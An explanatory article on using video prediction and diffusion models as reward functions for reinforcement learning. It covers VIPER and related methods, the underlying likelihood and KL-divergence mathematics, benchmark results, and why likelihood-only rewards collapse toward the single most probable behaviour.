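# Video Generation Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning

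## How a video model can supply a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. A video generation model is a neural network trained on a large body of footage to predict or synthesize new frames. Since 2023, several research groups have used video models trained on recordings of a behaviour, or on internet images and video, to score what a simulated robot or a game-playing program does. If the score is good enough, nobody has to write a reward by hand. The main doubt is that a video model measures how typical a behaviour looks, and typical behaviour may not be successful.

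### Agents, policies and returns

The program that learns is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in this field is usually a camera image or a game screen, and takes an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. The environment then changes and a reward comes back. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory tutorial, describes the reward as a number that rates how good or bad the current state of the world is. The agent's goal is a large return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1, so that

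return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is an average over possible outcomes because both the policy and the environment can involve chance.

Reinforcement learning does not specify where the reward comes from. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that treatments of the subject often take the reward as given and fixed. In a video game, the score usually works as the reward, but for a robot that is supposed to open a door, someone has to design one.

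### Why rewards are hard to write

The easy choice is a sparse reward, where the environment gives 1 when the door is open and 0 at every other moment. This reward is hard to get wrong, but learning from it is slow. An arm that moves at random will almost never open a door, so nearly every attempt earns zero and the policy has nothing to improve on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, treats this as a separate difficulty from getting the reward right, because even a correct reward can be very hard to optimize.

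The alternative is a dense reward, which the robot gets at every step, for instance for moving the gripper closer to the handle. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2023) argues that designing one takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible on a real robot, because the formula needs quantities, such as the exact position of the handle, that are available in a simulator but not from a camera.

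A dense reward can also lead an agent to learn the wrong behavior. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again for the whole match. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent maximizes the reward as written but doesn't do what the designer wanted. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) attributes part of the problem to tasks with conflicting objectives that a human has to trade off. In driving, for example, the reward has to account for both making progress and avoiding collisions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied eight sanity checks to published driving rewards and found that flaws were prevalent and that rewards were usually designed by trial and error.

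One safe way to add hints is to give the agent γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) on top of the true reward, where Φ is any score of how promising a state is. Leaving the discount aside, touching the ball earns Φ(touching) − Φ(not touching) and letting go loses the same amount, so the loop earns nothing. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to a constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Someone still has to come up with Φ.

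Each new behaviour also requires repeating this work. Luo, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* that existing algorithms can make a simulated humanoid stand, but standing with hands on hips, kneeling or doing the splits each needs its own reward.

### Videos without actions

People can often film a behaviour that they could not easily put into a formula. A demonstration video shows the desired behaviour but not the actions that produced it. For example, it shows an arm reaching a handle but not the motor commands. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) argue that such videos are easy to acquire at scale, for example from YouTube. By contrast, *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models in robotics, describes expert demonstration data for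 robots, which includes the actions, as extremely expensive to collect.

One way to learn from video without recorded actions is to estimate the actions with an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive observations and predicts which action led from one to the other. A policy can then imitate the estimated actions, but its quality is limited by the accuracy of the estimates. The other way is to use a video model to turn the video into a reward and let the agent find its own actions by trial and error.

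Most of the experiments do not fully support the argument that video is useful as a reward because it is plentiful. For their control and game tasks, Escontrela and colleagues recorded agents that had already mastered the task using the true reward. For their robot-arm tasks, they recorded a motion planner with full access to the simulator's state. They list the need for expert video from the same environment as a limitation. Huang and colleagues also relied on scripted or previously trained experts. These experiments show that video can replace a reward once a competent demonstrator exists, but they are much weaker evidence about what a robot could learn from YouTube. Luo and colleagues come closer to that goal, since they used a generally trained image model and no demonstrations from the environment.

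### Likelihood, entropy and divergence

Four quantities from probability theory recur in these methods, and all four can be defined with a coin toss. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.4. All logarithms here are natural.

- The log-likelihood of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it: ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 for heads and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92 for tails.
- The entropy is the average of the negative log-likelihood when the outcomes come from the model itself, here 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 ≈ 0.67, and it measures how unpredictable the coin is (0 for a coin with two heads, 0.69 for a fair one).
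- The cross-entropy is the same average when the outcomes come from some other source: a fair coin, scored by this model, gives 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.92 ≈ 0.71.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the cross-entropy minus the source's own entropy, here 0.71 − 0.69 = 0.02, and it is zero only when source and model agree.

For a video model the outcomes are frames, and the "other source" is the agent, whose behaviour produces frames of its own. Log-likelihoods add up: ten heads in a row have a log-likelihood of about −5.1. In the same way, the log-likelihood of a whole video is a sum with one term per frame,

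ln p(video) = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + ln p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

where the bar means "given". This decomposition is what makes the quantity usable in reinforcement learning. Each term can serve as the reward for one step, and their sum, without discounting, is a return.

### Autoregressive video models

An autoregressive video model predicts a video piece by piece, each piece from those before it. Pixels make poor pieces because there are so many of them. A 64 × 64 colour image holds 12,288 numbers, so an image encoder compresses each frame first. VQ-GAN, the usual encoder here, reduces the image to a small grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned codebook. The index of that entry is a token. Escontrela and colleagues encoded 64 × 64 images as 8 × 8 tokens for simple scenes and 16 × 16 for busier ones, so each frame became 64 or 256 tokens.

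A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then learns to predict the tokens in order. At each position it outputs a probability for every entry in the codebook. To score a frame that the agent has produced, we look up the probability of the token that actually occurs at each of the few hundred positions and add the logarithms, as in the coin calculation. This takes a single pass through the network and doesn't require generating any video, which is a large part of why Escontrela and colleagues preferred this kind of model.

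The likelihood is approximate in two ways. It is computed for the tokens rather than the picture, because an exact likelihood for the picture would require an intractable sum over every combination of tokens. It is also based on only a limited window of past frames. Escontrela and colleagues found the token likelihoods good enough for their tasks, but they also report that a token grid that is too small can lose important objects, such as the ball in the Atari game Breakout. If the ball is lost, the reward cannot respond to its position.

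### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step. Mei and colleagues describe diffusion, together with its close relative flow matching, as the dominant design for current video models. Training starts from a clean image or video and mixes in random noise:

noisy = √a × clean + √(1 − a) × noise

The fraction a runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) down to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network takes the noisy version and the noise level and predicts the noise. The denoising error is the squared difference between the added noise and the predicted noise, and training reduces it. To generate a video, the model starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts.

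The prediction can also depend on extra information, such as the preceding frames or a text prompt. In classifier-free guidance, a widely used training scheme, a single network learns to predict both with and without the prompt. Image generators use the difference between the two predictions to steer the picture towards the text, and this difference is also useful for computing rewards.

Obtaining a likelihood from a diffusion model takes more work. The model could reach a given frame from pure noise along countless denoising paths, and the exact probability would have to add up all of them. What one can compute is a lower bound, the variational bound:

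ln p(x) ≥ average of [ ln p(x and its noisy versions) − ln q(noisy versions given x) ]

Here q is the known process that adds noise, p is the model's process for removing it, and the average is over random draws of the noise. The gap between the two sides is a KL divergence, which is zero if the model reverses the noising exactly. For models that predict noise, the bound is a constant minus a weighted sum of denoising errors, so a frame that the model denoises well gets a high bound. Huang and colleagues apply diffusion to tokens, using random tokens as noise, and calculate the bound directly from the token probabilities. In both versions the score depends on the noise drawn, so the same frame can get slightly different scores each time it is scored.

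### Four routes from a model to a number

The most direct way to get a reward from a video model is to use the log-probability it gives to the agent's next frame. Escontrela and colleagues base VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards) on this log-likelihood reward.

Diffusion Reward, the method of Huang and colleagues, bases its reward on how uncertain the model is about the next frame, whereas VIPER uses the likelihood of the frame that actually came next. Its conditional entropy reward is the negative entropy of the predicted next frame, given the past frames. The reasoning is that a model trained on expert videos will be more certain about what comes next when the recent frames look like an expert's.

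Both methods need demonstration videos to define the task, but text can also define it. TADPoLe (Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning) adds noise to the agent's frame and compares the denoising predictions with and without a text prompt. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that the prompt changes the prediction more when the frame fits the description.

The remaining route is to generate a video for the agent to match. *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a text-to-video model the first camera image and a written instruction, then rewards the agent for similarity to the generated frames. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same with a pretrained video model fine-tuned on manipulation footage. This is harder than scoring because the model has to produce a usable plan. Mei and colleagues note that current video models still produce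 physically impossible footage, with objects that appear, vanish or deform, and an agent cannot match such footage.

These rewards are seldom used alone. Huang and colleagues add the sparse task reward to theirs, as do Luo and colleagues on their robot-arm tasks, so success there is not evidence that the video or image model is enough by itself. Chen and colleagues use no environment reward. Adding rewards from the Φ recipe to a task reward doesn't change which policy is best, because their total depends only on where an episode starts and ends. Adding log-likelihood rewards can change it, because they add up to the log-probability of the entire video, which depends on the path.

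### Exploration bonuses

Many methods also add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. Two versions are common. Random Network Distillation trains one network to reproduce the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed, and rewards the agent in proportion to the error. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. Plan2Explore trains several models to predict the next step and rewards the agent in proportion to their disagreement.

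A reward can combine a bonus for surprise with a video model's score for predictability because the two refer to different experience. The bonus depends on what the agent has seen so far and fades with repetition, whereas a frozen video model depends on its training footage and keeps scoring in the same way. The combined reward favours states that are new to the agent but ordinary in the demonstrations. The right weight for the bonus is a practical matter and has varied from task to task.

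### The test suites

Five collections of tasks account for most of the simulated experiments. In the DeepMind Control Suite, simulated bodies ranging from simple mechanisms to a humanoid and a dog must learn to balance or move. The Atari suite consists of old console games such as Pong and Breakout, which the agent plays from the screen image. RLBench has a robot arm carry out household-style tasks and gives a very sparse reward after a long sequence of actions. Meta-World has a robot arm with a simple gripper do manipulation tasks such as closing a window or pushing an object. Adroit has a dexterous robot hand open a door, use a hammer and turn a pen.

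Escontrela and colleagues used 15 tasks from DeepMind Control, 7 from Atari and 6 from RLBench. Huang and colleagues used 7 from Meta-World and 3 from Adroit, and Chen and colleagues report on 11 Meta-World tasks and 2 on a real robot. Every suite has a true reward or success signal, which researchers can withhold from the agent during training and then use to check whether behavior that the video model scores highly also completes the task.

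## The likelihood of the agent's next frame as the reward

The log-likelihood reward needs little beyond the video model itself, because a model that predicts tokens already outputs the probabilities that make up the reward. VIPER, which Escontrela and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2023, gives the agent no game score or success signal. After each action, the agent receives the log-probability that a frozen video model assigns to the resulting frame.

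### The algorithm step by step

Two networks have to learn from the expert videos before the agent starts training. The VQ-GAN learns from single frames. Its encoder turns a frame into tokens, its decoder turns the tokens back into a picture, and training makes that picture resemble the original. Computing the reward requires the encoder but not the decoder, which is useful for viewing the video model's predictions.

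The transformer learns next. Escontrela and colleagues took its design from VideoGPT, a video generator from 2021. Training maximizes

sum over all frames and all positions of ln p(token | earlier tokens in the same frame, tokens of the preceding frames)

which is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy between the videos and the model. Both networks then stay fixed, and neither of them ever receives an action.

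The agent learns in a loop:

1. The policy picks an action, and the environment returns the next frame.
2. The VQ-GAN encoder turns that frame into tokens.
3. The transformer receives the tokens of the last few frames and of the new one. The sum of the log-probabilities of the new frame's tokens is the video reward.
4. The program adds an exploration bonus, multiplied by a weight β.
5. The old frame, the action, the reward and the new frame go into a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience.
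6. The reinforcement learning algorithm draws samples from the buffer and improves the policy.

With a context of k frames, the reward for the action at time t is

rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xₜ) + β × bonus

Escontrela and colleagues derive the bonus from the KL divergence between the agent's videos and the video model's, and compute it with Plan2Explore and Random Network Distillation.

Step 3 takes one pass because the transformer gets the true tokens of the new frame as input (teacher forcing), so it can compute the probability at every position in parallel. Generating a frame would take one pass per token.

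The video model is frozen, so a frame's video reward doesn't change during training, and the video rewards already in the buffer stay valid. A discriminator that keeps training alongside the agent scores the same frame differently over time.

The video reward replaces the environment's, so the reinforcement learning algorithm needs no changes. Escontrela and colleagues released code that pairs VideoGPT with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns its own model of the environment and trains the policy inside it. This agent uses two predictive models. The video model is trained on expert videos, takes no actions as input and supplies the reward. DreamerV3's model is trained on the agent's own experience and predicts both the result of each action and the reward, so the policy can train on imagined steps without running the video model on each one. Escontrela and colleagues also ran DeepMind Control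 tasks with DrQ, an algorithm that learns directly from stored images, which supports their claim that the reward does not depend on one particular learner.

### Tokens in place of pixels

Computing the exact likelihood of an image would require summing over every possible combination of tokens, and there are too many to sum. An 8 × 8 grid with a codebook of, say, 256 entries allows 256⁶⁴ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Escontrela and colleagues instead score only the grid that the encoder chose.

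Two frames with the same tokens therefore get the same reward, however different they look. The tokens can easily omit the ball in Breakout because it is so small. The original game draws it about two pixels wide and four tall on a 160 × 210 screen, so after shrinking to 64 × 64 it covers roughly one of the 4,096 pixels. On an 8 × 8 grid, each token has to describe a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. Leaving out the ball hardly changes how well the VQ-GAN reconstructs the image, so training does little to preserve it. If the tokens omit the ball, the rewards for a hit and a miss differ only later, when a brick disappears or the player loses a life.

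A 16 × 16 grid reduces each patch to 4 × 4 pixels, which makes it easier to keep small objects, but it gives the transformer four times as many tokens to process as an 8 × 8 grid. If every token attends to all the earlier ones, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the same stretch of video needs about 16 times as many.

### One frame's reward, worked through

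Suppose a frame has only four tokens, and the video model was trained on videos of a simulated figure walking. Two tokens show the background, one the thigh and one the foot. The table compares a frame in which the leg continues its swing with one in which the leg jerks backwards.

| Token | Swing continues: probability | Log | Leg jerks back: probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, left | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
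| Background, right | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Thigh | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Foot | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Reward (sum) | | −0.94 | | −4.27 |

The normal step's reward is 3.33 higher than the jerk's, so the model assigns it about 28 times the probability. Most of the gap comes from the thigh. The foot in the second column still gets a probability of 0.30 because the transformer predicts it given the misplaced thigh, and a foot usually sits at the end of a leg. The reward therefore penalizes an odd movement mainly once, at the first token that reveals it.

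The reward is never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. Its size also depends on the number of tokens per frame. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, a frame would earn −6.7 with 64 tokens and −27 with 256. A bonus weight β that suits one token grid may be far too small or too large for another. Negative rewards also give the agent an incentive to end the episode early, where it can, because stopping avoids the remaining penalties. Adding a constant to every step's reward removes that incentive but can create one to prolong the episode.

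The sum also weights every patch equally, whether it shows the gripper or a piece of wall, so an object that is very important to the task may contribute only one or two of the 64 terms. In a clean simulator, the background is easy to predict and adds almost nothing, so the moving parts account for most of the differences between frames. In busier footage, flickering light or passing people could change the reward more than the task does.

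### How much of the past the model receives

A single frame shows where things are but not how they are moving. A pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be going left or right, so a model with one frame of context has to spread its probability over both, and would reward an agent almost equally for swinging either way. With two or more frames, the model can infer the direction and speed. A longer context can also show what stage of a task the agent has reached, for example whether it picked up an object a moment ago.

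The window of past frames drops its oldest frame whenever a new one comes in. Two episodes that differ only before the start of the window therefore get the same reward from that point on, even if only one has already completed the task.

The ablations, which are experiments that change one component of a method at a time, tested context length among other choices. Memory use grows quickly with context length. Sixteen frames come to 1,024 tokens on an 8 × 8 grid and 4,096 on a 16 × 16 grid. Frame skipping, which gives the model only every nth frame, can save memory. With a skip of 4, sixteen frames cover about 64 steps.

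The paper gives a frame skip of 1 for DeepMind Control, but the example command that Escontrela and colleagues published loads a reward model whose name indicates a context of 16 frames and a skip of 4. A model that predicts four steps ahead gives a different reward from one that predicts the next step, so anyone comparing a rerun with the published curves would want to know which model produced them.

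### Results on 28 tasks

Escontrela and colleagues used 28 tasks from three suites and trained one video model per suite, so a single model supplied the reward for all 15 DeepMind Control tasks.

Escontrela and colleagues found that the video model gave high rewards to expert sequences and low rewards to random ones. The reward should pass this test before it is used to train an agent, but the test is easy because random motion looks nothing like the demonstrations. A learning agent needs the reward to rank mediocre attempts against each other, and only the training runs can show whether it does.

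"Video Generation Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning" compares VIPER with two kinds of agent. The Task Oracle trains on the environment's own reward and shows how well an agent can do when someone has already written a reward. Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP) learns from the same videos as VIPER and rewards the agent for fooling a discriminator. One version of AMP has a discriminator for each task, and the other has a single discriminator for all the tasks in the suite.

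On DeepMind Control, VIPER scored slightly below the Task Oracle and above both versions of AMP. AMP did much worse with a single discriminator than with separate ones. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the single discriminator may have learned to classify every frame of the current task as fake, which would give the agent the same bad reward whatever it did. The video model can't learn this shortcut because it never trains on the agent's frames.

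On Atari, VIPER came close to the performance of the agent trained on the game score and again outperformed AMP, although hiding the on-screen score from the video model helped. The results are averaged as human-normalized scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Scores in some Atari games go far above the human level, so a mean over only seven games can depend heavily on one or two of them.

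RLBench is the only suite where VIPER did better than the Task Oracle. It did so because the oracle's reward was so sparse that the oracle rarely had anything to learn from, while VIPER had videos of complete solutions. This shows that expert video can be more useful than a sparse reward, which matters for robotics, but it doesn't show that a video reward would beat a well-designed dense one.

Escontrela and colleagues describe all of this as expert-level control, but they present the results as learning curves and aggregate plots with no table of scores, so they give no exact percentage to support the description. The reward may also be hard to optimize. *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers* (2024), which combines VIPER's reward with imitation learning, reports that the reward has a local maximum at stationary behaviour and could not reliably produce good behaviour without imitation learning.

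### A robot arm that the videos did not show

Escontrela and colleagues also tested generalization. They trained a video model on footage of two robot arms in RLBench, a Rethink Sawyer and a Franka Panda. The Sawyer performed 23 tasks and the Franka 30, with 20 in common, so the footage covered 33 different tasks and 53 of the 66 possible pairs of arm and task. In each of the remaining 13 pairs, the model had seen only the other arm perform the task.

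The next test used a pair of robot arm and task that was missing from the training videos. The model gave a higher likelihood to a reference run of the task than to random movement, and an agent trained on its reward learned the task. A method that copies actions would struggle here because the two arms have different joints and need different motor commands. With VIPER, the agent learns the commands itself, and the model only needs to predict roughly what the task should look like with the other arm.

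The experiment shows that a video model can recombine an arm and a task that it has seen separately, but the conditions were favorable. The model had 20 examples of the same task performed by both arms, which is a generous basis for learning what changes when the arm changes. The scenes also come from the same simulator, so the tabletop, objects and rendering stay the same. The experiment does not test a task that neither arm had performed, a new kitchen or footage of human hands, which are the cases that matter if the videos are to come from the internet. One missing pair is also a small sample for a test of generalization, and the other 12 might have been easier or harder.

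The method may have worked with such a small dataset because tokens are local. Most of the grid shows objects and table, which behave the same way whichever arm moves them, and the model has seen both arms in many positions. It still has to infer how the arm and the objects go together. If so, the method should fail where the arm's shape changes the solution, for instance when one arm has to reach around an obstacle that the other can reach over.

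### Other video models in the same role

The reward formula can use any model that assigns a probability to the next frame, and Escontrela and colleagues replaced VideoGPT with two alternatives on DeepMind Control.

MaskGIT is a transformer that fills in the tokens of a frame in several rounds. It begins with every token hidden, predicts all of them in parallel, keeps its most confident predictions and repeats the process for the rest. This generates images much faster than going token by token, but scoring a frame is slower than with VideoGPT, which needs one pass per frame where MaskGIT needed as many as eight. With MaskGIT, the reward took about 8 times as long to compute, and training as a whole took about 2.5 times as long. MaskGIT agents also performed substantially worse. Escontrela and colleagues suggest noisier likelihoods as a possible reason, since tokens predicted in the same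 round are not conditioned on each other.

The other alternative, BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), doesn't use probabilities. It trains a network to predict an embedding of the next frame, a list of numbers that summarizes the frame. The reward is the negative distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. BYOL is deterministic and makes a single prediction for each situation, so it works poorly when the future could go two ways. Suppose that a ball in the expert videos moves to −1 half of the time and to +1 the other half. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0. An agent whose ball goes to −1 or +1, as the experts' did, then gets a penalty of 1, while an agent whose ball stays at 0 gets none. A transformer that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each side and almost nothing to the middle correctly gives −1 and +1 a higher reward than 0.

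Escontrela and colleagues found that the deterministic model could not predict accurately more than a few steps ahead, and that agents trained with it often settled into a stationary pose. All three rewards measure how well the next frame matches a prediction, but only one of them trained good agents reliably, which suggests that the choice of model matters more than one would expect from the general method.

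### Likelihood rewards after VIPER

In 2023, Escontrela and colleagues expected that fine-tuning large, text-conditioned video models on expert footage would help the reward generalize. Later work that still uses next-frame likelihood has mostly dealt with a narrower problem, the match between the expert's videos and the agent's camera.

*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) introduces XIPER, which learns a likelihood reward from expert videos that look different from the agent's environment. It adds a second model that translates between the two visual domains. The agents trained only on the likelihood reward and were evaluated with the true task reward after 10 million environment steps.

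XIPER achieved higher returns than the baselines on most tasks in two suites based on DeepMind Control. VIPER did reasonably well without any translation in the suite where the difference was in colour, so a likelihood model can apparently cope with some simple changes in appearance. Two adversarial baselines, XAIL and TPIL-Dv3, performed poorly and learned unstably in both suites, which agrees with the earlier comparison between VIPER and AMP. TPIL-Dv3 trained for only 5 million steps because it had settled early into a local optimum.

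XIPER has so far been tested only on simulated bodies, and its success now depends on the translation as well as the video model. If the translation slightly changes the position of a leg, the likelihood model will penalize the agent for an error it didn't make.

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) also used VIPER's original method as a baseline, retraining VideoGPT with its original settings on 64 × 64 images from Meta-World and ManiSkill, another collection of simulated manipulation tasks. Unlike the 2023 experiments, it used separate expert videos for each task and added the likelihood to the sparse task reward and an exploration bonus, with weights chosen for each task. The video model therefore helped an agent that already had a signal of success, which is easier than replacing that signal.

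Methods that use a much larger video model can take the reward from something other than the likelihood of the agent's next frame. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) builds on Cosmos-Predict 2, a model pretrained on a large amount of footage related to robots and other physical agents. It improves a vision-language-action policy, a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The video model receives a few observed frames and a sequence of robot actions, each giving the gripper's pose and whether it is open or closed, and generates the frames that would follow. The policy can thus practise inside the video model, whereas VIPER's agent acts in a separate environment and uses the video model only for scoring.

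The reward in World-VLA-Loop comes from a reward prediction head trained jointly with the video model, Cosmos-Predict 2. One reason for this choice may be that Cosmos-Predict 2 learns by flow matching, which does not produce token probabilities that could be added up. The reward also means something different from a likelihood, since the head can learn to tell a successful grasp from a near miss even if the two videos look almost the same. World-VLA-Loop reports that joint training also helps the model generate more accurate futures, because it has to distinguish successful from failed executions. The drawback is that the head needs examples with known outcomes, including failures, while VIPER needs only recordings of the task done well.

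## Maximizing likelihood versus matching the demonstrations

VIPER adds an exploration bonus to the log-likelihood of the next frame. The bonus is supposed to speed up learning and also to help the agent reproduce the variety in the demonstrations. An agent rewarded only with the log-likelihood has no reason to reproduce that variety, because its best policy is to produce the single most probable video every time.

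### The most probable video

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. If someone flips it 1000 times, the number of heads will fall between 550 and 650 in 99.9% of attempts. Yet the most probable single sequence is 1000 heads in a row. Its log-likelihood is 1000 × ln 0.6 ≈ −511, a probability of about 10⁻²²², while any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a log-likelihood of 600 × ln 0.6 + 400 × ln 0.4 ≈ −673. Most attempts give about 600 heads only because there are so many such sequences. An agent that could choose how the coin lands, and was rewarded with the log-likelihood, would pick heads every time.

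The same happens with behaviours. Suppose the demonstration videos show a simulated figure crossing a room, and it walks in 50% of them, hops in 30% and crawls in 20%. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each way of crossing as a single outcome and assume that the video model has learned the three probabilities exactly. An agent that always walks scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. An agent that copies the mix scores

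0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −1.03

so the faithful copy does worse. No mix can beat −0.69, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term.

Language models have the same problem when developers fine-tune them with reinforcement learning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that maximizing a reward alone turns the model into a degenerate distribution. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model.

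### Adding the agent's entropy

Matching the demonstrations means making the KL divergence between the agent's videos and the video model's as small as possible. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent produces video x, and p(x) the probability that the video model gives it. Then, averaging over the agent's videos,

KL(q, p) = average of [ln q(x) − ln p(x)]
= average of [−ln p(x)] − average of [−ln q(x)]
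= cross-entropy − entropy of the agent's videos

Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as maximizing the expected log-likelihood plus the agent's entropy. The agent that always walks has an entropy of 0, so its total stays at −0.69. The agent that copies the mix has an entropy of 1.03, which raises its total to 0. The copying agent now scores higher, and no agent can score above 0 because a KL divergence is never negative.

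Both terms split into one term per frame, since the log-probability of a video is a sum over frames. Apart from a term for the opening frame, which the policy doesn't influence, the quantity to maximize is

sum over t of the average of [ln p(xₜ₊₁ | past frames) + entropy of q(xₜ₊₁ | past frames)]

The left-hand term is VIPER's video reward. The equivalence is exact only without a discount, so it is approximate for VIPER's DreamerV3 agents, which used a discount factor of 0.995.

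If the entropy has a weight b, the objective can be rewritten as

average of ln p(x) + b × entropy = b × [ln Z − KL(q, p^(1/b) / Z)]

where Z is the sum of p^(1/b) over all videos. Only the KL term depends on the agent, and it reaches zero when q equals p^(1/b) / Z. So the best agent raises each probability to the power 1/b and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the figure crossing the room, this gives:

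| Entropy weight b | Walks | Hops | Crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |

A weight below 1 exaggerates the demonstrators' habits, and a weight above 1 weakens them. With b = 0.5, the coin would land heads about 69% of the time instead of 60%.

*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) aims to match the agent's distribution to the expert's, but formalizes this as minimizing the cross-entropy alone, without the entropy term. Its reward grows as the agent gets closer to the nearest expert data points. By the arithmetic above, the cross-entropy is lowest where the expert's data are densest, so in principle an agent could minimize it by staying there.

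### Collapse and mode seeking

An agent that does minimize KL(q, p) can still leave out behaviours, but only if its policy cannot represent them all. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* gives the example of demonstrations that pass a tree on the left and on the right. To put numbers on this example, suppose half of the demonstrations pass one metre to the left of the trunk and half one metre to the right, each group with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the policy can only draw its position from a single bell curve.

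A narrow curve on one side has a KL(q, p) of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 because it ignores half of the demonstrations. A curve wide enough to cover both sides has a KL(q, p) of about 3.7 because it often puts the agent in the middle, where the demonstrators never went. The agent therefore settles on one side, and *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) notes that the side depends on the initialization and the mix of demonstrations.

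The imitation literature calls KL(q, p) the reverse KL and KL(p, q), with the demonstrations first, the forward KL. The forward KL heavily penalizes an agent for missing something the demonstrators did, but has no explicit penalty for doing something they never did. It would favour the wide curve, which puts the agent within half a metre of the trunk's centre in about 38% of runs. This is a good reason to prefer the reverse KL, and for some tasks a single dominant route is enough. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) adds that the reverse KL compares agent and expert at the states the agent reaches, so it also covers the situations its mistakes lead to.

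The concentration of a reverse-KL agent is milder than the collapse under log-likelihood alone, because a more flexible policy would fix it. A policy that could draw from two bell curves would pass the tree on both sides in the right proportions. An agent rewarded only with the log-likelihood would always walk across the room, even if its policy could represent all three ways of crossing.

The video model itself learns by minimizing the forward KL divergence, from the demonstrations to the model, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations. This pushes the model to cover everything in the footage. A transformer that predicts tokens can represent two separate routes without filling the gap between them, but any probability it does put there reduces the agent's penalty for driving towards the tree.

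### Why VIPER's bonus is only an approximation

The entropy term requires the probability of the agent's frames under its own policy, which VIPER doesn't compute. VIPER instead adds an exploration bonus, which doesn't measure this entropy.

The DreamerV3 runs use the Plan2Explore bonus from *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020). The bonus is the disagreement between the predictions of several networks, which Sekar and colleagues derive as an approximation of information gain. Information gain is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part that comes from randomness, which more data cannot remove. As data accumulate, the networks converge on the same average prediction, so the bonus falls to zero even where the environment is random.

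A bonus of this kind can be small when the entropy is large, or the reverse. An agent that alternates between walking, hopping and crawling has high entropy but earns almost no bonus once it has learned to predict the results of each. An agent that always takes the same action, which leads it into an unfamiliar corner, earns a large bonus at first, but its entropy is zero if the environment is deterministic.

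In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) point out that prediction-error bonuses, including Random Network Distillation, stop affecting the policy once the predictor has learned everything. VIPER used Random Network Distillation with DrQ. If it trained until that point, only the log-likelihood would remain, which is maximized by the most probable video. The bonus can keep the agent from settling too early, but it doesn't make the final behaviour match the demonstrations.

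Escontrela and colleagues tested the bonus on DeepMind Control by varying its weight β from 0 to 1. At 0, the policy's behaviour collapsed. Performance improved as the weight rose and was best at 1. The KL argument predicts this collapse, but it also fits a simpler explanation that they give: an agent that optimizes a dense reward like the log-likelihood can get stuck early in a local optimum, and a bonus for novelty helps it escape. The ablation can't separate the two explanations because it measures task performance, not how varied the successful behaviour is. It does show that the likelihood reward needed the bonus on these tasks. The best weight of 1 is unrelated to b = 1 in the table above, because the variance of a few networks' predictions and a log-probability summed over 64 tokens are on different scales.

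Under some conditions, an agent can account for the real entropy with little computation. *IL-flOw* (Chang, Gamboa Higuera et al., 2022) starts from the same KL decomposition and assumes that the environment is deterministic and that any two successive states reveal the action taken between them. Different actions then always lead to different next states, so the entropy of the next state equals the entropy of the policy's actions plus a term for how strongly an action affects the state. If that term is roughly constant, the algorithm can ignore it and reward the entropy of the policy's actions, which is easy to calculate.

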